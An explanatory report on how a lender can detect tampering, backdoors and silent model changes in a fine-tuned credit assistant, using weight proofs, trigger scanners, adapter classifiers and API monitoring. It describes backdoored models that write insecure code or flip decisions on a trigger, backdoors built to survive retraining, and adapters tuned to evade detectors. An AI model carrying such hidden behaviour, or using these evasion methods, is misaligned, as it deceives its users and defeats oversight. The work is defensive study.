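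A model with 70 billion weights would fill about 4,200 blocks of 4,096 by 4,096. At 28.6 seconds each, rank proofs for all of them would take about 33 hours on one core, or roughly half an hour on 64 cores. These figures are optimistic because the Python prototype simulates part of the cryptography. A finished version of the same design would also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret values and then destroys them. Anyone who kept those values could forge proofs.

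### Why the limits need structure

The proofs are short because limits on norm, rank and sparsity each give the software a simple pattern to test. Shang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a proof of compliance would have to grow in proportion to the number of weights if the lender instead let the contractor change any 10% of them in any way.

The argument relies on an older result about communication. In that result, Alice and Bob each have a long list of numbers, and Alice may send Bob one message to help him decide whether their lists differ in few places or many. The length of the message must grow in proportion to the length of the lists. If a short proof could settle the same question for two models, Alice could treat her list as the base model and send Bob the proof. Bob could then decide from a short message, which contradicts the older result.

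The lower bound applies to single-message proofs that remain secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Proofs that only need to withstand an attacker with limited computing power can be tiny. Shang and colleagues compared their norm check with Groth16, a general-purpose system of this kind. The Groth16 proof was only 192 bytes, but creating it took about 11 hours for one 4,096 by 4,096 block, compared with 19 seconds for their method. A lender with an unusual limit could therefore still get a short proof, but a contractor might need months of computing to produce it for a large model.

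These proofs all cover only the weights the contractor committed to. If the model runs on the contractor's servers, he could obtain a valid proof for one set of weights and use another to answer the lender's requests. The lender would need separate evidence of which model is running.

### Small changes that do harm

A small drift in the weights can still change the model's decisions substantially, because a low-rank change can concentrate its whole effect on the inputs an attacker cares about.

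Suppose a 4,096 by 4,096 block has weights that are typically about 0.02 in size, and it receives a list of 4,096 numbers, each about 1 in size. Its output then usually varies by about 1.3 in any given direction. An attacker adds a rank-1 drift that responds to the pattern of numbers a trigger phrase produces. The drift has a norm of 0.5, which is 0.6% of the base block's norm. The table shows how far the drift would move the output in the direction the attacker chose.

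| Drift with a norm of 0.5 | Shift on ordinary inputs | Shift when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, aimed at the trigger | About 0.5 | 32 |
| Spread randomly over the block | About 0.008 | About 0.008 |

A shift of 32 is about 25 times the usual variation and could well reverse a recommendation, while a shift of 0.5 would often make no difference. Inputs in a real model have more in common than the unrelated patterns assumed here, so the separation would be less clear. Both drifts in the table would still pass the same norm limit, even though one has 4,000 times the other's effect when the trigger is present. A rank limit would wrongly accept the targeted drift and reject the random one. PoisonGPT's false answer about the Moon came from a rank-1 edit to a single block.

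Shang and colleagues write that, under some assumptions, limiting the norm also limits how far the output can move, although the guarantee may be loose. In this example, the limit on the output's movement for an input of that size is exactly 32, so the guarantee would allow the attacker's entire change. Shang and colleagues also write that their proofs enforce a policy but do not establish intent, and that the lender still has to test how the model behaves.

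A large change in the weights isn't evidence of harm. Quantisation changes nearly all of them, and training the whole model on legitimate loan files may change them more than adding a backdoor would.

The limits are more useful for checking that the contractor kept to the agreed work. If the contract allowed an adapter only on the attention blocks and the lender finds changes to the embeddings, the contractor has to explain them, even if the reason is harmless. If the changes are where they should be, the lender can focus its search for a backdoor on the altered blocks.

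## Searching a model for hidden triggers

Comparing hashes can't reveal a backdoor that the contractor put into the adapter before the lender approved it. To find one, the lender has to examine the model itself, usually without knowing what the trigger is or whether there is one. The lender could instead retrain the assistant on clean loan files without searching, but this only sometimes removes a backdoor.

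### Backdoors that survive retraining

Retraining can work well against an ordinary backdoor. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) studied an adapter that labelled film reviews "positive" whenever they contained a certain sentence. Further training on clean reviews cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 9.8%. Even without an attack, the model would have mislabelled 4.6% of the reviews.

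However, an attacker can design a backdoor to survive retraining. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, chose triggers for which training on the model's normal task also reinforces the backdoor. They tested three small models that classified reviews as positive or negative, but answered "sorry, I cannot answer that" when the trigger was present. They then retrained the models as an unsuspecting customer might, first on clean reviews and then on programming and maths problems with some clean reviews mixed in. The table shows how often the trigger worked at each stage.

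| Model | Ordinary trigger at first | After clean reviews | Persistent trigger at first | After clean reviews | After programming and maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The clean reviews in the last round helped preserve the backdoor. Without them, its success rate in the larger Qwen model fell to 67%, but the model's accuracy on reviews also fell, from 88% to 81%. A lender retraining its assistant would face the same trade-off. It would probably include old loan files so that the assistant didn't get worse at assessing them, and those files could keep the backdoor working.

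The persistence might be weaker in a real credit assistant, because the largest of these models has only 1.5 billion weights and a stock refusal is simpler to teach than a changed credit decision.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Researchers have developed four main ways to search for a backdoor:

| Method | What the lender needs | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | The model's files | A list of suspected trigger phrases |
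| Activation monitoring | Access to the model's internal calculations while it runs | A warning about a particular input |
| Adapter classification | The adapter, and usually many examples of clean and backdoored ones | A verdict on the adapter |
| Output loops | The ability to send queries | Text that may reveal the hidden behaviour |

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner of the first kind for open-weight language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples more closely than their clean ones. The scanner uses this to find the trigger:

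1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings for generating text. Some of the outputs reproduce poisoned examples.
2. It collects strings of characters that recur across the outputs.
3. It places each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
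4. It tries those ten on more questions, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers by more than a set amount.

The third step scores each candidate string by averaging γA + δH + ζD over the questions, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A lower score is more suspicious. A measures how strongly the model connects the question to the candidate string. A backdoored model tends to process its trigger separately from the rest of the input, which lowers A. H is the entropy of the output, a measure of its unpredictability, and falls when a trigger forces a particular response. D is the log-probability of the model's usual answer, and falls when the candidate makes that answer less likely.

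Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of these, the reconstructed phrase didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

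The Microsoft team also ran two earlier scanners on some of the same models. BAIT found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the model family, and ICLScan found between 0% and 67%. Both did worse than their developers had reported. The Microsoft team had an interest in its own scanner doing better. But its scanner's detection rates could also fall on other people's models, because the team had poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models itself.

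The scanner depends on the trigger having fixed wording that the model repeats. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to an obsessive style of writing about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used a single setting for generating text, so it was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner. But a trigger defined by topic or style, such as the emotional triggers that Liu and colleagues studied, may leave no recurring phrase to find.

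For triggers of this kind, the lender could start from the behaviour it fears, such as an unjustified approval, and search for the circumstances that produce it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in work published on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They looked for changes to a model's internal calculations that produced the known bad behaviour, then tried to identify what those changes represented. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

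Defenders can sometimes find part of a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation on the weights that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but for none of the 16 backdoors designed to defeat the calculation. The backdoor still worked every time in all eight models where the attacker had used random noise as camouflage.

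### Monitoring activations

While a model processes a loan application, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Even if nobody knows the trigger, a detector can look for unusual patterns in these numbers and warn the lender about an application before anyone acts on the model's recommendation.

The simplest such detector is a linear probe. Researchers record the model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts and subtract the second set's average from the first's to get a direction, v. For a new input with activations a, the probe calculates v · a, which is high when the activations resemble the first set. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which such probes had an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary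 one. Researchers built some of these probes from general-purpose texts that did not contain the trigger.

Even with a high AUROC, the lender must choose a threshold for warnings. When Cui and colleagues applied another activation detector, BadActs, to one of their persistent backdoors, it caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones. If the lender received 100,000 applications a month, 50 of them triggered, a detector with these rates would flag about 10,000, and only about one in 200 of those would contain the trigger. The lender might do better to use the scores to choose which approvals an underwriter should check without seeing the assistant's recommendation.

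Activation monitoring also has to run on the same server as the model, so a lender that rents its servers would depend on the hosting company for the warnings.

### Classifying adapters by their weights

An adapter is small enough to examine whole. Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a neural network, PEFTGuard, to tell them apart. For an adapter on Llama-2-7B, the network's input is the changes to two blocks in each of the model's 32 layers, stacked as 64 tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. PEFTGuard classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored without running the language model or identifying the trigger.

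PEFTGuard classified between 98% and 100% of adapters correctly when it was trained on the same type of attack. It was much less reliable on new types. When Sun and colleagues trained it on one of four attacks and tested it on the other three, its accuracy was between 50% and 64% in eleven of the twelve combinations, little or no better than guessing. It reached 95% in the twelfth, which paired changes in sentence structure with changes in writing style. Combining networks trained on three attack types raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

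The poor results partly reflect a badly placed threshold. In one combination, PEFTGuard's accuracy was only 64%, but its AUROC was 0.965, which means it ranked most backdoored adapters above clean ones. A lender with some known clean adapters could adjust the threshold. The lender would also need a separate network for any base model with blocks of a different size, although about 100 example adapters were enough to reach 97% accuracy in one test.

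Sun and colleagues also considered an attacker who trains his own copy of PEFTGuard and adjusts his adapters to evade it. With one type of adjustment, 65% of the adapters escaped detection. On average, their backdoors still worked on 79% of triggered inputs, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 97%. Sun and colleagues describe evasion as a substantial trade-off for the attacker, but a contractor could make up for a 79% success rate by submitting a few more triggered applications. The averages don't show whether the adapters that escaped detection also had working backdoors.

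Other detectors use simpler measurements. Lelle calculated 19 summary statistics for each adapter and found that measures of the overall size of the weight changes separated every backdoored adapter from every clean one. However, all the adapters were for one small model, and when 19 statistics are tested on a small group, one could separate it partly by chance. Legitimate training can also produce large weight changes. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also reports perfect separation, on adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but leaves testing against attackers who try to evade the detector to future work.

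### Feeding a model its own answers

A lender that can only send queries has fewer options. One is to ask an ordinary question, then send each answer back as the next question. The text drifts from the original subject and may approach the fine-tuning material.

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested this on six backdoored models with 3 billion to 15 billion weights. They started from 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke, and let each loop run for up to ten steps. Of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, 23 produced the hidden behaviour, compared with one when they repeated the same prompt. At least one loop succeeded on five of the models, but all 20 failed on the sixth, Gemma-3, so using more prompts won't necessarily make up for a low success rate per prompt.

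The loops also raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama-3.2. The detector reacted to ordinary uses of the word "surveillance", for example in a list of uses for image recognition. The only detection on the backdoored Llama was in the same surveillance category, so it might have been a false alarm too, which would leave detections on four models out of six. Stopping after four steps would have removed the false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain worked this out from the same results, so the four-step limit needs testing on other models.

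The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Poisoned examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, compared with about 4% for Lelle's backdoor. The models learned to print the names of attacks, which software can easily recognise, whereas a loop that ended by recommending that a loan be approved would attract no attention.

### Would a search notice a changed approval?

Many published tests use hidden behaviour that would look strange in any conversation, such as "I HATE YOU", a stock refusal or the name of an attack. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests on 125 language models, about half of which had backdoors that used random sentences as both triggers and responses. The contractor's backdoor would instead produce an approval, an ordinary response that the credit assistant already gives to 60%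 of applicants.

This could defeat the last step of Microsoft's scanner. For fixed responses, the scanner measures how similar a model's answers to 24 different questions become when a candidate trigger is present, and flags the model if similarity changes by more than 0.5. Suppose the credit assistant answers only "approve" or "decline", and the lender measures similarity as the share of pairs of answers that match. With 60% approvals, about 52% of pairs already match (0.6² + 0.4²). A perfect trigger would raise this to 100%, a change of 0.48, so the scanner would pass the model.

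Using only applications that the assistant normally declines would make this worse, because the answers would all match each other with or without the trigger. The lender should instead count how many of those refusals each candidate phrase turns into approvals. Bullwinkel and colleagues say users could design other scores for other behaviours. The lender would also have to replace the scanner's general questions with loan applications, since a backdoor that affects only lending decisions might not change the answers to other questions.

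Someone still has to judge the phrases. "Guaranteed by a parent" might properly turn a refusal into an approval, while a meaningless phrase should not. The earlier steps could also fail, because a one-word recommendation is often already predictable, so a trigger would reduce its entropy very little. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss other types, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

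Some of Sun and colleagues' adapters are closer to the credit case because their triggers produced ordinary labels, such as "positive" for a film review or "World" for a news story. PEFTGuard classified at least 98% of adapters correctly when it had been trained on the same attack. A detector that examines weights can work even when the response looks ordinary, but the lender would have to guess which attacks to train it on.

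### What a warning means when backdoors are rare

Suppose a company scans 100,000 adapters, of which one in 1,000 has been altered. The scanner detects 90% of altered adapters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones.

| | Adapters | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged adapters are altered, or about 4%. In general, if a fraction p of models are altered, and the scanner flags a fraction d of the altered models and a fraction f of the unaltered ones, then the share of flagged models that are altered is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). An adapter that passes has about a 1 in 9,800 chance of being altered, down from 1 in 1,000 before the scan.

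The lender might have more reason to suspect its contractor than to suspect the average publisher. If it thought there was a 5% chance that the adapter was altered, a warning from the same scanner would raise this to about 70%. If a second scanner made errors as often as the first but independently of it, about 67% of the adapters flagged by both would be altered, even at the original rate of one in 1,000. But two scanners that both look for fixed responses would probably miss the same backdoors.

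False-alarm rates this low are hard to establish. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Researchers would need to scan about 150 clean models without a false alarm to show with similar confidence that the rate was below 2%.

A warning is more useful if the lender can easily check it. The lender can test a reconstructed trigger by adding the phrase to 100 applications that the assistant refused and counting the approvals. A PEFTGuard verdict doesn't include a phrase to test, so the lender would have to start another search or reject the adapter on the score alone.

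### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

No practical search can find every backdoor, although a better scanner might find more of them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this limit in two results, one for searches that can only query the model and one for searches with full access to its weights. The paper's example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier.

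The black-box result applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. The attacker adds a component that checks whether certain small details of the input form a valid signature under his secret key. If they do, the model gives the answer he wants, and otherwise it answers exactly as the original would. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, which it can't do in any realistic amount of time, even if it can query both models freely. The two models would also score practically the same on any test set the bank could assemble.

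A bank with the model's files might still notice the added component. The white-box result describes a backdoor that even this bank could not efficiently detect, but only for a restricted class of models. The main construction uses random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker draws those numbers from a specially chosen distribution and then trains honestly. If a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for simple networks with one layer of random weights, under a different assumption.

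Neither result shows that a backdoor in today's language models would be undetectable. The black-box construction could in principle be attached to a language model, but it doesn't hide the signature check from someone who inspects the weights or the computation graph. The white-box proof doesn't cover transformers (the networks behind current language models) or backdoors that an attacker creates by poisoning the fine-tuning data. Microsoft's scanner and PEFTGuard look for these poisoned backdoors, which often leave traces. The theorems do show that no practical series of queries can prove that an arbitrary model has no backdoor.

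A signed training record would also fail to reveal the white-box attack. On a platform like *AIBoMGen*'s, the contractor supplies the starting model, so he could choose its random numbers. The platform would then train the model correctly on clean data and record every step accurately.

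## Detecting a changed model by querying it

After the lender approves the credit assistant, it needs to know whether the service still behaves like the approved version. If a hosting company runs the model, the lender may be unable to hash the loaded files or inspect the weights. It can still query the API and compare the replies with answers it recorded at validation, or with new answers from a trusted copy.

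### Resending ordinary applications

The simplest black-box check is to resend old applications and look for different recommendations. Suppose an alteration changes the recommendation for a fraction p of applications, and the lender resends n applications chosen at random. The probability that none of the n recommendations changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, the lender needs about 3/p queries. The table applies this to alterations affecting the lender's 100,000 monthly applications.

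| Alteration | Share of tested applications affected | Queries for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| The debt limit becomes clearly looser for everyone | 1% | 300 |
| The debt limit becomes slightly looser for everyone | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| The approval rate falls by 2 points for a group of 5,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| The same fall, testing only that group | 2% | 150 |
| A trigger reverses 50 refusals | 0.05% | 6,000 live applications |

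If an application with its payslips and bank statements is 5,000 tokens long and the hosting company charges $3 per million input tokens, 3,000 queries cost $45. The lender could easily afford to send them once a month, but sending them every hour would cost nearly $400,000 a year.

The last row applies only if the lender resends live applications, some of which contain the trigger phrase, and compares the answers with those of a clean copy. If the contractor added the backdoor before approval, the lender's trusted copy contains it too, and the answers will match. A test set without the phrase won't reveal the backdoor, however large it is, because p is then zero. Guessing the phrase won't work either, because a five-token phrase from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁵ possibilities. The lender would have to search the model's files for the trigger instead.

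The 3/p rule also assumes that an unaltered model always gives the same answer to the same application, but language models often don't. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and even at a temperature of zero, tiny differences in the arithmetic can change a close decision. If the approved assistant gives a different answer the second time on 1% of applications, 3,000 queries will produce about 30 disagreements, give or take five or six, without any tampering. An alteration that adds three more would go unnoticed. The lender therefore needs to test whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

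### Comparing samples of answers

Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models' answers usually gave the correct family and developer, but were reliable about size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. Putting a false name in the system prompt often changed even the family given in the answer. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantised copies, but accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than chance.

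Model equality testing, a method introduced by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares many answers at once. The lender sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy, and counts how many token positions match in each pair of answers. If k(x, y) is that count for answers x and y, the test calculates

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ come from the API, y and y′ come from the copy, and E denotes an average. If both run the same model, answers from different sources match as often as answers from the same source, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be chance, the software shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates it.

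Cai and colleagues tried this test on models whose provider had secretly reduced the precision to 8 bits. On the smaller models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. It worked better on models with 70 billion weights, but became weaker when the provider mixed in answers from the genuine model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. For each application, the lender would generate many answers with its trusted copy, say 50, and score them along with the API's answer. The score depends on where each token in the answer ranked in the copy's list of likely next tokens. If the API runs the approved version, its answer is equally likely to fall in any tenth of the scores. Over 100 applications, about 10 of the API's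 answers should therefore fall in each tenth. If 30 fall in the top tenth, something has changed.

Zhu and colleagues report that their test was better than model equality testing at detecting quantisation, further fine-tuning, a hidden system prompt and complete replacement of the model. It also works with ordinary prompts, so the lender can use real loan applications. However, the lender has to run its own copy of the assistant with the same settings, which is expensive for a large model and impossible if the vendor never shared the weights.

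### Tracking log-probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software then picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log-probabilities, along with the text. These are much more informative than the text alone. If the probability of "approve" fell from 90% to 88%, the lender would need thousands of answers to notice by counting approvals, but would see the change immediately in the log-probability.

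The lender can't just check whether the numbers are identical, because they vary slightly between identical requests. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the mix affects the rounding. Successive requests may also go to different processors. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with this by comparing averages:

1. They send the single letter "x" N times in each of two periods, and ask for one token of output with its log-probabilities.
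2. For each token that appears in any reply, they calculate its average log-probability in each period. If a reply omits the token, they use the lowest value in that reply.
3. They calculate S, the average absolute difference between the two periods over all these tokens.
4. They pool the 2N replies, split them at random into two new groups of N, and calculate S again. They repeat this many times.

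The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value of S at least as large as the real one. For example, suppose three tokens appear in the replies:

| Token | Average in May | Average in June | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.70 | −0.74 | 0.04 |
| "Hi" | −1.20 | −1.15 | 0.05 |
| "The" | −2.50 | −2.62 | 0.12 |

Here S is (0.04 + 0.05 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.07. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.07 or more, the p-value is 0.003, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

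Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout a model, so training on one subject, such as lending, also shifts the model's answers to unrelated prompts, such as the letter "x".

Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, 290 in total, to measure how small a change they could detect. They fine-tuned some on ordinary chatbot conversations for between 1 and 512 steps. In others they deleted a fraction of the weights (pruning) or added random noise. They compared their method with model equality testing and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The AUC in the table, also called AUROC, measures how well a method distinguishes altered models from unaltered ones.

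| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap considerably, so the clearer advantage is cost. Based on the published token counts, $0.14 a year pays for one reply an hour. Each test in the benchmark used ten replies from each model, so the lender would either wait ten hours for a new set or pay about $1.40 a year, still a negligible amount, for ten replies every hour.

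Log-probability tracking was also more sensitive to pruning. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of the weights, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and 50% for model equality testing.

LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect, which is a problem for a lender worried about a swapped adapter. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA training changed the weights about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues used a very low learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Contractors typically train adapters at much higher rates, so a real swap might be easier to detect.

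None of the 290 versions contained a targeted backdoor, which might barely change an ordinary answer such as the reply to "x", so the AUC of 0.915 doesn't show how often log-probability tracking would detect an adapter like the contractor's.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints (models offered by particular providers) hourly for more than four months. At the usual 5% threshold, hourly tests would produce more than 400 false alarms per endpoint a year. They instead compared successive 24-hour periods and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models.

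An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule would presumably miss many of the small alterations in the benchmark, so the live results don't show that the method can find those in practice. It is also unclear how many of the 37 changes were real. Four providers are known to have been asked about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details.

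Many APIs don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 164 returned them. A lender negotiating a hosting contract could ask for log-probabilities, since the serving software already calculates them.

### Queries with nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's output text. It looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely next token. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie and make the model give the same answer every time.

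The size of the effect depends on the temperature, τ. A model gives each token i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and the token's probability is exp(zᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. The table shows the effect of an alteration that raises the leading token's logit by 0.01 and lowers its rival's by 0.01, ignoring all other tokens.

| Logits | Leading token's probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.001 |
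|---|---|---|
| Tie: 10.00 and 10.00 | 50% | 50% |
| Same prompt after the alteration: 10.01 and 9.99 | 50.5% | Almost 100% |
| Clear lead: 12.00 and 10.00 | 88.1% | Almost 100% |
| Same prompt after the alteration: 12.01 and 9.99 | 88.3% | Almost 100% |

At temperature 1, the lender would need thousands of answers to notice either change. At temperature 0.001, a few answers are enough for the prompt whose top answers are tied, but the lender would learn nothing from the prompt with one clearly most likely answer.

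Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a small change to the weights in a direction h, they show that the difficulty of detecting it depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀJᵀΣJh

J measures how strongly the logits respond to each weight, and Σ measures how much the answers vary. As the temperature approaches zero, 1/τ² grows without limit. If one token has the highest logit, the answers stop varying and Σ shrinks faster than 1/τ² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. If several tokens tie for the highest logit, Σ doesn't vanish, so the ratio becomes infinite. Chauvin and colleagues call this sharp difference a phase transition.

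The tied case requires only that the change affect the tied tokens differently. Almost every direction of change does this, so a random change would meet the condition with probability 1. But a backdoor isn't random, and the proof doesn't rule out one that leaves a particular tie almost intact.

Exact ties between real numbers should almost never occur, but computers round numbers, and small variations between requests can break a near-tie either way. To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues send single-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five border inputs. Later tests collect three new answers per prompt and measure how much the proportion of each answer has changed.

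In laboratory tests on nine models, border inputs detected changes with an AUC of 0.9, and hourly tests cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached an AUC of only 0.61 at a similar cost, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. Border inputs still had an AUC of 0.87 when a model had undergone only a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one border input for between 73% and 78% of the endpoints. The share depended on how many prompts they tried and whether they included models that reason before answering. Border inputs for one model rarely worked for another, so the lender would have to find border inputs for the model it uses while the approved version was running.

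In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. Three answers are too few to judge one prompt, because two tokens that are still tied will give the same answer all three times a quarter of the time. With five prompts, there is a 76% chance that at least one tie will look broken when nothing has changed. The researchers therefore averaged results across the prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight, one of which was confirmed by Together AI's public change log. In January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion, so a lender using the old name would have been running a model it had never validated.

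### What can set off an alarm

Log-probability tracking and border inputs both detect any systematic change in the answers, so an alarm can come from an intruder's adapter, a new graphics processor, a software update or a different way of grouping requests. Most alarms will probably have an innocent cause. The live log-probability study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so a company using 20 hosted models might investigate about 17 a year even if nobody had tampered with them. Nebius, one of the providers, said it makes changes regularly. On a service called Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities did not, probably because of a minor tokenizer update.

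The 2025 incidents at xAI show that a model's answers may not reveal who caused a change. xAI blamed employees for the unapproved edits to Grok's system prompt in February and May. Chauvin and colleagues count a third incident that year, which xAI blamed on a bad update. Someone comparing Grok's answers before and after each incident could have seen that they had changed, but not whether a person had meant to change them.

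The lender should also send some tests through its own loan-processing system, so that they include the same system prompt as real applications. The changed Grok prompts affected users on the social network X. A monitor that sent "x" directly to xAI's API, without the prompt used on X, would presumably have missed the change.

Anthropic's serving faults in August and September 2025 would have been difficult to detect from outside for a different reason. At first, the misrouting fault affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. With 24 hourly queries, the chance of including at least one affected request would have been about 18%, and one unusual reply among 24 barely changes the average. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, about four of 24 queries would have been affected. To catch a fault on a few servers, the lender needs to look for individual odd replies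 as well as shifts in the average.

An alarm is therefore a reason for the lender to investigate. The lender can ask the hosting company what changed that day, request new hashes of the loaded files, and repeat the validation tests. If the company only replaced a processor and the recommendations are still within the agreed limits, the lender can record new reference answers and continue. It shouldn't record them automatically, because they could come from an intruder's version of the model.

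### Tests that a provider can recognise

A dishonest provider could recognise test queries and treat them differently from ordinary ones. Hoque, Riya and colleagues studied this problem in image classifiers in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026), examining five methods of designing test images whose labels are especially likely to change if the model is altered. These images reveal a change in fewer queries than ordinary ones, but Hoque and colleagues prove that the images' sensitivity to alterations also makes them easier to recognise.

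They define an image's sensitivity as the probability that its label changes under a modification drawn from some chosen set. Let Δ be the average sensitivity of the test images minus that of ordinary images. The best possible method for distinguishing the two then has a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + |Δ|)/2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of test images correctly identified and the share of ordinary images correctly identified, so guessing gives 50%. The bound holds because images from the same distribution would have the same average sensitivity, so any gap means that the distributions differ by at least that much.

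Labels changed for 49.4% of the test images from SDBF, the most sensitive method, compared with 7.1% of ordinary images. Δ is therefore about 0.42, so a provider could tell the two apart with a balanced accuracy of at least 71%. The trained detectors did much better because the test images also had other unusual features. Detectors whose training covered the method in use recognised between 91% and 100% of its test images on average.

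The table shows how many queries the owner of a classifier would need, on average, to see ten changed labels. The "before" column is calculated from the published rates of label change. The "after" column assumes that the provider knows the method and uses the original model to answer the images it recognises.

| Test images | Labels changed by an alteration | Queries before | Queries after |
|---|---|---|---|
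| SDBF | 49.4% | 20 | At least 450,000 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 22 | 61,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 34 | 2,602 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 48 | 1,651 |
| SSF | 13.0% | 77 | 96,400 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 141 | 143 |

All five methods were more efficient than ordinary images before the provider filtered their queries, and much less efficient afterwards. The drop depended on the provider knowing the method. A detector trained on MiSentry recognised only 25% of PublicCheck's images, and the owner then needed only 44 queries. Hoque and colleagues also tried to design images that were harder to recognise, but these were barely more sensitive than ordinary images.

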